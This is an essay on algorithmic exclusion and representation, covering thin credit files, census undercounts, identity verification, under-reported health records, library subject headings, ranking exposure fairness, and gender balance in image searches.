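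In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, a policy proposal published by the Brookings Institution, Tucker (2025) makes the same point by dividing prediction into two steps. A system first learns from existing data, then uses data about an individual to make a prediction about them. She compares a failure at the second step to a car entering a tunnel. The satellite navigation has an accurate map but has lost the car's position, so it cannot show the driver which lane to take. The comparison understates the problem a little, because a driver knows that the signal has gone and expects it back within a minute, while a loan applicant may never learn that her file was empty.

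Tucker sometimes uses "exclusion" to mean that a system returns no output, and sometimes to mean any "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data", which would include a wrong prediction based on a thin file. The narrower meaning is more useful, because someone with no score and someone with an unreliable score face different problems. In *Algorithmic Exclusion*, Albert and Delano (2022) had already applied the phrase to groups that designers leave out, on purpose or otherwise, when they develop a system, and denied that the goal should be to include everyone.

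### Why some people leave so little data

Poorer people tend to produce less of the data these systems use. Boston once offered residents Street Bump, an app that used their phones' sensors to detect potholes as they drove. Neighbourhoods with fewer smartphones and smaller data plans would have reported fewer potholes, however bad their roads were. The city eventually had its own staff drive around with the app. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers. It concludes that models in India fit people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men, and further exclude the half of the population without internet access.

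Other people have plenty of records, but nobody can join them together. A company needs a key, such as a name, address or phone number, that stays the same across databases. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters, and phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year. Tucker also recounts that researchers studying mortgages found more misspellings and missing addresses in the records of Black borrowers, which made those records harder to match. This is an anecdote from conference talks, but it suggests how careless clerical work could leave someone missing from the combined data.

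Even data brokers, which compile and sell consumer profiles, know less than their reputation implies. In one test that Tucker describes, researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked 14 brokers to give each person's age and gender based on their browser cookies. The best broker had an answer for 14,342 people, while half the brokers had answers for fewer than 550. Sapiezynski (2024), summarising five field tests of 15 brokers, reports that brokers were more likely to have profiles of people with higher incomes or in affluent areas, and that those profiles were more accurate.

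Scarce data can also cause a system to show an advertisement too often. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show advertisements for criminal-record checks beside names typical of Black Americans. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker later ran their own advertisements on searches for 865 names and found a mechanism that can produce this pattern without prejudice. The advertising system shows a new advertisement freely until it has enough data from searches to estimate whether people want it. Distinctively Black names are rarer, so collecting that data takes longer and an unwanted advertisement stays up longer.

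### Auditing predictions that nobody made

An audit of a system's outputs can miss the people for whom the system produces none. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender's program can score 950 people in the first group and approves 570 of them. It can score only 600 in the second group and approves 360. The approval rate among people with scores is 60 per cent in both groups, so the program looks fair. Among all applicants, the approval rate is 57 per cent in the first group and 36 per cent in the second.

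Auditors rarely check whether a system lacks data about some people. Tucker notes that only one of the twelve components in a published scheme for auditing algorithms concerns input data, and that it covers whether the data are representative but not whether they exist.

Tucker proposes modest changes to legislation. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, would make federal agencies report on what they do about "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms. Tucker would add "exclusion" to that list. She would also require "representation audits" to identify people who lack the data a system needs, and she proposes similar additions to the European Union's AI Act. She does not recommend what should happen once an audit finds exclusion.

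Tucker argues that filling in missing values, for example with the average for similar people, works when a few are missing, but a person with no relevant data has no row in the dataset to fill in. Her research on data brokers also suggests that real systems seldom try to fill in missing data and instead return nothing.

Firms might respond by producing bad predictions to avoid being caught with missing ones. Tucker accepts the risk but thinks a bad prediction at least leaves something to examine, whereas at present a firm could avoid scrutiny by making no prediction. A bad prediction is probably better than none for an auditor, but less obviously so for an applicant who now has a poor score instead of a blank that a loan officer might have asked her about.

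She also argues that exclusion should be easier to police than bias, because software can log and count missing inputs without knowing anyone's race or sex. In *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers*, an article for MIT's business school about the same proposal, Burnham says that exclusion can be harder to detect than bias. Both can be true, because a lender can count the applicants whose files came back empty, but not the people who never applied because they expected a refusal or never saw the offer. The lender also still needs group labels to find out whether the empty files belong mostly to one group.

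The hardest objection is that missing data can protect people. Tucker's examples of what it can protect them from include software that helps American immigration officers find undocumented people, and government efforts to use housing data to identify citizens in public housing who live with them. In the 2023 paper she adds that someone at high risk of illness may get health insurance more easily if the insurer doesn't know about the risk. She therefore limits her proposal to cases where a prediction would increase the person's welfare, and exempts people who have deliberately avoided leaving data. She thinks this exemption also answers the worry about mass surveillance, and stresses that firms would have to document gaps in their data, not collect more.

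These limits are sensible but hard to apply. A firm can't know in advance which gaps are harmful, because whether a credit prediction benefits someone depends on the result. It also can't tell from a blank field whether someone pays cash because he distrusts banks or because no bank would have him. It could ask, but that would mean collecting data from people who may not want to supply any. And for a firm under pressure to reduce its missing predictions, the cheapest way is often to buy more data about everybody.

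### No credit record, or a thin one

Missing data have been studied most closely in credit. American lenders rely on scores calculated from records at three national credit bureaus. People get no score if they have no record, or if their record is too short or too old. Creditworthy people can struggle to borrow for this reason, according to *New research report on the geography of credit invisibility* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The problem tends to persist because people usually build a record by repaying loans.

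In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 26 million American adults were "credit invisible", meaning they had no credit record. Advocates and journalists repeated the figure for a decade, but it was about twice the correct number. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explains that the original data left out records containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with only those records were counted as invisible. The original count also wrongly treated people as having a record if the only entry was a lender's inquiry about them, which lowered the estimate slightly.

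| Share of US adults | December 2010, first estimate | December 2010, corrected | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction matters less to borrowers than it seems to, because it mostly reclassified people from having no record to having an unusable one. The share without a score in 2010 fell only from 19.3 to about 18.4 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) currently counts 7 million people with no record and 25 million with a file too thin to score, together about one adult in eight.

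Whether a file is too thin to score also depends on the scoring model. The CFPB used a commercial model with a fairly narrow definition of a usable record. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports a claim that a newer score, VantageScore 4.0, covers 94 per cent of adults.

The CFPB has no list of people without credit records, so it estimates their number by subtracting the number of credit records from the Census Bureau's count of adults. Anyone missing from both is also missing from the estimate. This hardly affects the national total, but it could distort comparisons between groups that the census counts unevenly. When Kambara published the correction in June 2025, the CFPB had not yet worked out how the new figures differ by group, so its older breakdowns are still based on the faulty data.

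A thin file can hurt people who do have a score, because the score is then a less reliable guide to whether they will repay. Suppose a lender rates creditworthiness on a scale where the average applicant is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, and it approves anyone whose creditworthiness it estimates at 60 or more. It knows that scores contain noise, so it pulls each score back towards the average:

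estimate = 50 + w × (score − 50), where w = 100 / (100 + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, w is 0.8, and an applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 and a loan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 11, w is about 0.45, and an applicant with the same score gets an estimate of 59 and no loan. The lender has used the same average and cut-off for both applicants and has made no statistical mistake.

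Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried to measure how much this matters. They linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records and marketing data, and studied people who applied for mortgages. A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether she fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a car loan, within two years. On the usual measure of how well a score ranks defaulters below people who repay, the widely used VantageScore 3.0 did 7 per cent worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent worse for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

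Blattner and Nelson found that most of the gap came from the credit files themselves (X in Tucker's notation) and very little from the models fitted to them (β). Differences between the files, such as having few loans, a short history or only one type of credit, accounted for about half of it. To test whether a shortage of minority borrowers in the training data was the cause, they built their own models from up to 219 items in each credit report. Training separate models for each group did little to close the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight.

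They then estimated what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. To do this, they needed to know how well lenders judge applicants close to the cut-off. Under an American law, regulators periodically examine whether banks lend in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there just before an examination. The banks would otherwise have narrowly refused the extra borrowers, so these borrowers' defaults show how well the banks screen applicants near the cut-off.

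The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If it were the same, the share of minority applicants who got a mortgage would rise by 8 percentage points from about 35 per cent, closing roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain would come from refusing fewer people who deserved a loan.

For low-income applicants, equal precision would add only 0.8 points. Noise can also help people. If the invented lender's cut-off were 45, it would refuse an applicant who scored 40 under the more precise score (an estimate of 42) but accept the same applicant under the noisier one (45.5). With better information, lenders would therefore approve some low-income applicants and turn away others whom they now approve by mistake.

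The 8-point estimate comes from a model that assumes competitive lenders and normally distributed risks, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. It also describes the effect of perfectly equal information, which nobody knows how to provide. Still, this is much closer to a proper test of the causal reading than the story of Lerman's Camden worker, because it holds the applicants' underlying risk constant and changes only what the lender can see.

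Better software may help somewhat more than Blattner and Nelson imply. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it performed better on poor-quality data. The two findings are compatible, since a model can improve predictions for a group without making them as accurate as those for other people.

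The alternative is to add more data to credit files. Rent is an obvious candidate because, unlike mortgage payments, it normally doesn't count towards an American's credit history. Tucker calculates from census data that Black households occupy 8 per cent of owner-occupied homes but 19 per cent of rented ones. However, one company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent, lenders may ignore the information, and a law compelling landlords to report could push rents up. Tucker says the effect on racial gaps is unknown. As a cheaper first step, she suggests telling people who ask about a credit decision what data were missing when the agency made it.

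### The census and the vaccine formula

Some systems need only a count of people and no data about individuals. Tucker's example is Tiberius, the American government's system for allocating COVID-19 vaccines when they were scarce. She says it used the 2018 American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, and that undercounting would have left some groups short of vaccines. She gives undercounts of 1.5 per cent for renters, 3.3 per cent for Black Americans and 4.5 per cent for Hispanic Americans.

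The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) confirms the first two figures but puts the Hispanic undercount at 4.99 per cent. It also reports a 5.64 per cent undercount of Native Americans on reservations, whom Tucker doesn't mention. White Americans were overcounted by 1.64 per cent and Asian Americans by 2.62 per cent.

A bigger problem is that all these figures describe the 2020 census, while the vaccine system used a 2018 survey. The Census Bureau scaled that survey to population estimates that started from the 2010 census. The 2010 census undercounted Black Americans by 2.06 per cent and Hispanic Americans by 1.54 per cent, so Tucker's figure for Hispanic Americans is probably about three times too high for this purpose.

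The effect on vaccine allocation would also have varied by place. If a government allocates doses by population, an undercounted area gets too few for everyone who lives there, including the people the census did count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) estimates that the 2020 census missed 5.04 per cent of people in Arkansas and overcounted Hawaii by 6.79 per cent. A formula based on those counts would give Hawaii about 12 per cent more doses per actual resident than Arkansas. In the 2010 census, however, no state had a statistically significant undercount or overcount. Tiberius may still have sent too few doses to some neighbourhoods, but Tucker's figures can't show that it did.

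This is also not exclusion in her narrower sense. She partly concedes this when she calls Tiberius a simple example, unlike systems that take in data in real time. A clinic can vaccinate a woman whom the census missed, and the harm, if any, is that the clinic runs out of doses sooner.

The Census Bureau estimates how many people it missed by running a second survey on a sample of homes. After the 2020 census, it completed interviews at 114,000 homes and looked for each resident in the census records. Suppose the survey finds 90 people in a neighbourhood and 81 of them are in the census. The census then appears to have reached 90% of residents, so if it correctly counted 180 people there, the true population is about 200. This works only if people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missed by the survey, and a family that avoids officials may avoid both.

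A survey implied that the census missed 2.79 per cent of children under five, but a separate estimate, built mainly from birth and death records, put the figure at 5.4 per cent. Researchers needed the survey to detect children the census had missed, and the birth and death records to detect those the survey had missed.

The national total was accurate to within the survey's margin of error, because overcounts cancelled out undercounts. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found that the differences between groups had grown since 2010. By law and long practice, the survey does not alter the census count, though the Census Bureau has looked into using it to improve later population estimates. Officials who distribute money or services using the original count therefore know roughly which groups it omits.

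### People without papers

An official can turn away a person who has no proof of identity, even with no doubt that she exists. UNICEF estimated in December 2024 that 150 million children under five had no birth registration, down from nearly 230 million in the UN's 2014 figures. About 50 million more were registered but had no birth certificate. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people of all ages had no official proof of identity.

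Like the UN's older counts, these totals don't measure how much anyone loses by lacking a document, but a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand comes closer. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) studied what happened when shops distributing subsidised food began to check customers' identity against Aadhaar, the national biometric database. The value of food received fell by about 10 per cent among households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. The check did not, by itself, reduce theft from the programme.

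Those households were already on the ration list and entitled to the food. They lost some of it because the state added a requirement they could not meet. The experiment supports the claim that a lack of visibility causes unfair treatment, but only in a system that demands a particular record.

### Too many records

Public agencies often hold more data about poor people than about others, the reverse of the cases described so far. American county governments hold details of medical treatment for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but usually not for people with private insurance. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, examine what happens when a county uses such records to predict which families are at risk.

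Suppose two mothers each had three episodes of treatment for depression last year. The one on Medicaid has a 3 in the county's file. The privately insured one has a 0, the same as a woman who had no treatment. Akpinar and colleagues write this as

x = z × ξ

where z is the true number, x is the recorded number, and ξ is 1 if the county receives the records and 0 if it doesn't. The county never sees ξ. An empty credit file at least looks empty, but this 0 looks like good news, so a check for missing inputs of the kind Tucker recommends would not find it.

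The researchers tested the effect using one county's records of newborn children. They trained a model to predict which children the authorities would remove from their families within three years, then retrained it after setting the mental and behavioural health records of all privately insured mothers to zero. When selecting the tenth of families at highest predicted risk, or fewer, the retrained model chose Medicaid families about 10 per cent more often. It also chose Black families more often, since Black mothers in the county were more likely to be on Medicaid. The true effect may be larger, because the original data probably already lacked many records of private treatment.

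Deleting the health records made the model select Medicaid families less often than it had with the original data, but it sharply increased the selection of Black families when the county selected fewer than about 7 per cent of families. Correcting the weights doesn't solve the problem either. In tests on other data, a program with the right weights sometimes treated the groups more unequally than one with the wrong weights, because it gave full importance to a history that was available for only some people. The researchers' own method, which estimates how much is missing for each group and allows for it, did better on partly artificial data, but they have not tried it in a working agency.

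Being selected can help a family. The model imitated one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to offer voluntary help to parents of newborns, so the privately insured mother with depression may miss out on that help there. But the writer Virginia Eubanks has argued that the county's separate tool for screening reports of child abuse unfairly targets poor families because it relies on data about people who use public services.

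*Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, by Madden, Gilman and colleagues, similarly describes how data collected about poor Americans harms them, while allowing that the same systems could widen their opportunities. When a mother on Medicaid who has never had a credit card applies for a loan, the bank may have no data about her, while a social worker may have a file with years of entries. To judge her fairly, the bank would need more data about her, while the social worker would need either more data about wealthier families or less about her.

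## How catalogues and search rankings decide who is found

A person or work can have a full and accurate record in a system and still go unnoticed by the people who would want it. Whether they find it depends largely on the words that describe it and on its place in a list of results.

In an invented example, a library buys *Picking Season*, a memoir by a woman who crossed into the United States without papers and worked on fruit farms. Neither the title nor the author's name shows that the book is about migration, so a search for "undocumented immigrants" will miss it unless a cataloguer has described its subject in the record.

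### What a subject heading does

Cataloguers add subject headings from a controlled vocabulary, a list that gives each topic one authorised name. Many libraries around the world use the Library of Congress's list. A reader who finds one book on a topic can follow its heading to the others, whatever their authors called the subject.

Readers can't be expected to know the authorised name, so the list also needs cross-references from other names. In July 2026 the Library of Congress (2026) approved "Angika speakers", for people who speak Angika, a language of eastern India, in a companion list of terms for groups of people. It recorded cross-references from four other names, including "Anga speakers" and "Chhika-Chhiki speakers". It also added cross-references to "Beninese" from "Dahomeyans" and two similar words, because Benin used to be called Dahomey.

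Catalogues also use name records to connect the different names an author has published under. If the woman who wrote the memoir *Picking Season* once published poems under her maiden name, a reader who loved the memoir may never learn that the poems exist unless a name record connects the two names.

Subject headings still affect which books a keyword search finds, even in catalogues that can search summaries and tables of contents. In 2005, Tina Gross and Arlene Taylor checked where the search words appeared in the records that keyword searches retrieved. In more than a third of the records, at least one word appeared only in the subject headings, so the search would have missed those records without the headings. The share was still high when they repeated the test years later in a catalogue with summaries and contents lists. They didn't measure how often readers failed to find what they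 needed, but a book without headings clearly has less chance of being found.

The Library of Congress generally creates a subject heading when a library has a work that needs one. Other libraries can propose headings, and the Library of Congress (2026) publishes the proposals for comment before it approves them. The April 2026 list included "African Americans--Relations with Aboriginal Australians". A community that nobody writes books about will therefore tend to have no heading, and the first book about it may be catalogued under a broader one until somebody proposes a specific heading.

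### Berman, Olson and the imagined reader

Some headings insult the people they describe. Sanford Berman, an American librarian, was working in Zambia when Black colleagues told him that "kafir", a word in the Library of Congress list of headings, was as offensive to them as the worst racial slur in America. He went through the list looking for similar problems and published *Prejudices and Antipathies* in 1971. Tignor (2017) counts 225 suggested changes in the book, all to headings about people.

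Berman thought many headings could be reworded, but not "Jewish question", which he said "richly merits deletion". According to the extracts in *Contra Berman* (Durusau, 2010), he wanted "Yellow peril" removed even as a cross-reference.

Removing the cross-reference can make books harder to find. A historian of anti-Asian propaganda will probably search for "yellow peril", because propagandists used that phrase, and without a cross-reference she may find only books with the phrase in their titles. The Library of Congress now often keeps an old heading as a cross-reference, as it did when it replaced "Afghanistan--Literatures" with "Afghan literature" (Library of Congress, 2025). The old heading is harmless in that case, but a slur kept as a cross-reference is still visible to anyone browsing the list.

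Joan Marshall, a librarian who wrote about Berman's book when it came out, thought the problem went deeper than careless wording. In *LC labeling*, she blamed the philosophy behind the headings, as set out in the library's 1951 manual. Cataloguers following the manual had to choose terms with the reader in mind, but their choices would depend on which reader they imagined.

In *The Power to Name* (2002), Hope Olson traced the idea of a single catalogue language for everybody back to Charles Cutter, whose nineteenth-century cataloguing rules put the convenience of "the public" first, as if the public were one person. Olson argued that such a catalogue has to treat some people's point of view as normal and everyone else's as a departure from it. For example, a list with a heading for women engineers but none for men engineers implies that an engineer is a man unless otherwise stated. Yet deleting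 the heading would make books about women engineers harder to find. Olson proposed making openings in existing lists for the groups they exclude. She didn't think a better universal list would solve the problem, since any list has limits.

Berman's campaign was slow but had considerable success. When Steven Knowlton checked the 225 suggestions in 2005, the library had adopted 39 per cent almost exactly as proposed and another 24 per cent in part.

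### The dispute over "Illegal aliens"

The best-known dispute over a subject heading concerns people like the writer of *Picking Season*. The Library of Congress introduced "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993, according to the encyclopedia article *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)*. In 2014, students at Dartmouth College found the heading during their research and began campaigning against it.

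The library at first refused to change the heading, arguing that it was the legally accurate term. It reversed itself in March 2016, saying the phrase had "become pejorative" (quoted by Connecticut College). According to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016), the library planned to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead and to revise about 6,900 catalogue records.

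Within weeks, Representative Diane Black introduced a bill to forbid the change. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* counted 35 cosponsors, all Republicans. Fox News' *GOP House moves to require Library of Congress to use term* reports that the House Appropriations Committee also voted to dictate the library's wording, over objections from Democrats who said that politicians should stay out of cataloguing. Congress had never before intervened over a subject heading. The Library of Congress kept the old heading for another five years, though some libraries dropped it from their own catalogues. Harvard's was one of them, as Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’* describes.

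On 12 November 2021 the Library of Congress finally replaced the heading "Illegal aliens" with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The American Library Association welcomed the decision in American Libraries' *Library of Congress Changes Illegal Aliens Subject Heading* (2021). The new headings kept the word "illegal" but applied it to the immigration rather than the person. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun still objected, and Hot Air's *Cruz, Braun slam Library of Congress decision to change labeling* (2021) complained that the library had abandoned the language of American law. In March 2026 the encyclopedia article still gave the 2021 pair as the replacement.

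The old heading probably didn't make *Picking Season* much harder to find. The heading had cross-references from phrases such as "Illegal immigrants", so a reader who started from one of those could still reach the book if the catalogue's software followed the cross-references. The author's complaint would be about how she was portrayed. Every library that owned her memoir labelled her an illegal alien, which is a representational harm even if she lost no readers.

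The new headings may even make such books slightly harder to gather. The Federal Depository Library Program's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”* lists government documents with their headings before and after the change. A report on estimating people's legal status used to have one subject heading and now has two, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". "Noncitizens" also covers foreign students and permanent residents, so a reader interested only in people without papers has to combine the two. A report on illegal employment is now under "Foreign workers" and "Illegal immigration", so a search for "Noncitizens" alone could miss it.

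### A vocabulary written by the people it describes

Groups can also write their own vocabularies. The Homosaurus, a list of terms for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer subjects, grew out of a thesaurus that an archive in Amsterdam developed for its own collections. A volunteer editorial board now maintains it online. Its terms are much more specific than those in most general lists can be, and the board can change them without waiting for the Library of Congress.

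A library record can hold a Homosaurus term beside a Library of Congress heading, so readers can find the book through either. But somebody has to add the term to each record, and a small library that copies its records from elsewhere may never do it. The term also doesn't help readers whose catalogue doesn't search it. The Homosaurus gives the LGBTQ+ community control over how it is described, but whether readers find the books still depends on thousands of separate libraries.

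### How position turns into exposure

A good description gets an item into the results, but not necessarily near the top. If a search for memoirs returns 400 titles, few readers will look at the 300th. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure through the share of users who look at its position. They estimate that share with a discount that is standard in research on search engines:

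exposure at a given rank = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

Their main example is a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable.

| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
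| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Sorting by relevance is the usual rule, and it serves employers best on the standard measures, but it gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30 per cent less exposure, but the formula gives 45 per cent. The women's average relevance is only about 4 per cent lower, so the ranking turns a small difference in relevance into a large one in exposure, even though all six applicants have records and none is badly described.

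Singh and Joachims propose several possible constraints. The one that addresses this example most directly makes each group's exposure proportional to its relevance:

average exposure of men / average relevance of men = average exposure of women / average relevance of women

Here the men would get an average of about 0.56 and the women 0.54. A single fixed order can't usually achieve this, so the website has to show different orders to different employers. A simple way is to put the men first in 53 per cent of searches and the women first in the rest. Singh and Joachims use an algorithm that finds the mixture of orders most useful to employers among those that satisfy the constraint.

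A stricter constraint gives both groups equal average exposure, whatever their relevance. In a near-identical version of the example, this lowered the ranking's usefulness to employers by only about 0.4 per cent. But if the women's relevance fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, the constraint would still produce the same ranking, and roughly every second applicant would be unsuitable. A third constraint applies to clicks, which depend on both exposure and relevance.

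These calculations depend on estimates of how much attention each position gets and how relevant each item is. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) discusses evidence that an item that looks very different from its neighbours attracts more attention than its rank predicts. Singh and Joachims assume the system already knows each item's relevance. They point out in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage in relevance might come from 3 per cent of employers being prejudiced, but they leave that problem aside.

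### Taking turns at the top

A rule for groups can leave individuals badly off. Even if women as a group get their share, the woman whom the website always places last of the three gets much less than the first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore apply the idea to individuals and add up attention over many searches. Their rule is that

total attention received / total relevance

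should be the same for everyone. Imagine two guesthouses that suit travellers equally well. One of them has to come first in any given search, but they can take turns. If one has had less attention than it deserves so far, the system moves it up next time.

The method limits how much each reordering can reduce the quality of the results, because a traveller shouldn't have to scroll past unsuitable guesthouses so that their owners get attention. Biega and colleagues report that the method distributes attention more fairly while keeping quality high. They also describe cases in which everyone should get equal attention regardless of relevance, such as a list of election candidates, or a ranking that seems biased in a way nobody can confidently correct.

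If every individual gets attention in proportion to relevance, so does every group. The website can therefore protect women, or a minority its operators don't know about, without recording anyone's group. This avoids the difficulties with missing group labels, but only if the relevance scores are fair. If the system scores a group's members too low, they will get too little attention, even though it is proportional to their scores. Checking for that usually requires group labels.

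Averaging attention over time also hides hardship. A guesthouse that gets no attention in summer and plenty in winter may satisfy the formula over the year, even if it goes bankrupt in September before the winter attention arrives.

### What image searches have shown

Picture searches raise a different problem, because the people in the pictures are seldom looking for work. Someone who searches for "welder" to illustrate a talk may also form an impression of who becomes a welder.

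Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, collected the top 100 Google images for a range of jobs in July 2013. After excluding searches that gave unusable results, they compared 45 jobs with American employment statistics. They estimated that in a job where half the workers were women, about 45 per cent of the pictures would show women. The gap was much larger for "CEO". Women were 27 per cent of American chief executives but 11 per cent of the pictures, according to Langston (2015), a university news report on the study.

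Later counts found gaps of a similar size. *An Image of Society* (2021) found that women made up 42 per cent of the people pictured for a job that was half female in 2020, and that people of colour made up 16 per cent of those pictured for a job where they were 22 per cent of the workers. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected pictures for 3,495 occupations and social roles in August 2020 and could match 685 occupations to official data. On average, men were about 54 per cent of the workers and 57 or 58 per cent of the people in the pictures.

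Women are under-represented in image search results, though usually by a few percentage points, less than in the much-quoted "CEO" search. It is less clear that searches exaggerate stereotypes by making mostly male jobs look even more male and mostly female jobs even more female. Kay and colleagues found some sign of this, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) also found men over-represented in most jobs, and women's pictures lower down the page in many. But by one measure in HR Dive's summary of the same research, the pictures were more mixed than the workforce, since one gender held at least 80 per cent of the posts in 38 per cent of the jobs but dominated the pictures in only 21 per cent of the searches.

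Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and three months later in 52. Men made up about 90 per cent of the results in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30 per cent in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality on a standard index tended to have more men in the results, though the index accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between countries in the second round.

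*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that people who judged faces in Google's pictures consistently thought the women looked younger than the men, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. Make-up and photo editing might explain some of that gap, but it also appeared in pictures of celebrities whose true ages were known. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Film studios' preference for young actresses presumably explains part of the IMDb figure.

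All these researchers chose the search terms themselves. *Perceptions in Pixels* criticizes this practice in a field that has concentrated on narrow sets of queries such as job titles. The counts show what a person would see if she typed "chemist" into an image search, but not how often people search for it.

### Whether the pictures change anyone's mind

Six experiments in the same papers tested how such pictures affect the people who see them. Kay and colleagues asked participants what share of workers in a job were women, waited two weeks, showed them eight pictures with an altered gender balance, and asked again. Participants' first guesses were fairly accurate, and the pictures changed their guesses only slightly.

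In the experiment's statistical model, the gender balance of the pictures had a weight of 0.07 in the second guess, while the first guess had a weight of 0.80. Switching from all men to all women would therefore raise someone's estimate by about 7 percentage points, and correcting the "CEO" results from 11 to 27 per cent women would raise it by about one. Others often cite the result as a 7 per cent shift in opinion, which makes it sound larger than it was. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but the experiment measured opinions only once, straight after participants saw the pictures.

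In an experiment published in 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google. Some looked for a picture of each of several occupations, others looked for a written description in the news, and a control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Those who searched for pictures then associated the occupations more strongly with one gender, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who searched for text did not differ from the control group. The researchers also measured unconscious bias, but they call that result only suggestive, and the difference between pictures and text was not statistically significant.

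The experiment on age used a similar design with 459 people. Participants who had just chosen a picture of a woman guessed that people in the occupation were 1.75 years younger than the control group did, while those who had chosen a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. Participants were randomly assigned to search for pictures or not, but those who searched picked the man or woman themselves. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female could have chosen a young woman for that reason.

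Vlasceanu and Amodio found the largest effects in the most artificial setting. They showed 130 Americans image search results for four jobs that most people know nothing about: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wigmaker). Some sets of pictures had nine men for every woman, as in the Hungarian results for "person", and others had equal numbers. Participants picked a woman as the more likely member of the profession 58 per cent of the time after balanced results and 31 per cent after male-dominated ones. After balanced results, they were also more likely to choose the woman when offered one male and one female candidate for the job. Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, found that mostly female results shifted judgments towards women.

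Familiarity with the job plausibly explains the difference from Kay and colleagues' result. People who have met dozens of nurses have little to learn from eight pictures, but someone who has never heard of a peruker has no other information. Search results may therefore matter most for children and people looking up an unfamiliar career, though neither experiment tested that.

Only Vlasceanu and Amodio showed that pictures changed a hiring choice, and the choice was hypothetical. The 2025 paper by Guilbeault and colleagues also reports an effect on hiring preferences, but its evidence is weaker. People in its control group gave a higher ideal hiring age for occupations they associated with men. Pictures of occupations can't have caused this pattern, because the control group had searched for apples and guitars instead. None of the experiments followed an employer filling a real post, so it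 is plausible but unproven that representational harm leads to allocative harm.

### Who gets a Wikipedia article

On Wikipedia, volunteers decide whether a person gets an entry. About a fifth of the biographies on the English-language site are about women, up from roughly 15 per cent in 2014, when volunteers began organised efforts to write more of them.

Wikipedia's main test for whether a subject gets an article is notability, which usually means substantial coverage in independent, published sources. This test can repeat earlier neglect, because editors have fewer sources to cite for a scientist whom newspapers ignored. The physicist Donna Strickland had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in October 2018. An editor had rejected a draft that May because it did not show that she was notable enough.

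Wikipedia editors can also nominate articles for deletion. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied nominations between 2017 and 2020 and reported in 2021 that biographies of women made up less than a fifth of all biographies but typically more than a quarter of those nominated. She also found that editors were more likely to question the notability of women who met the criteria than of men who did.

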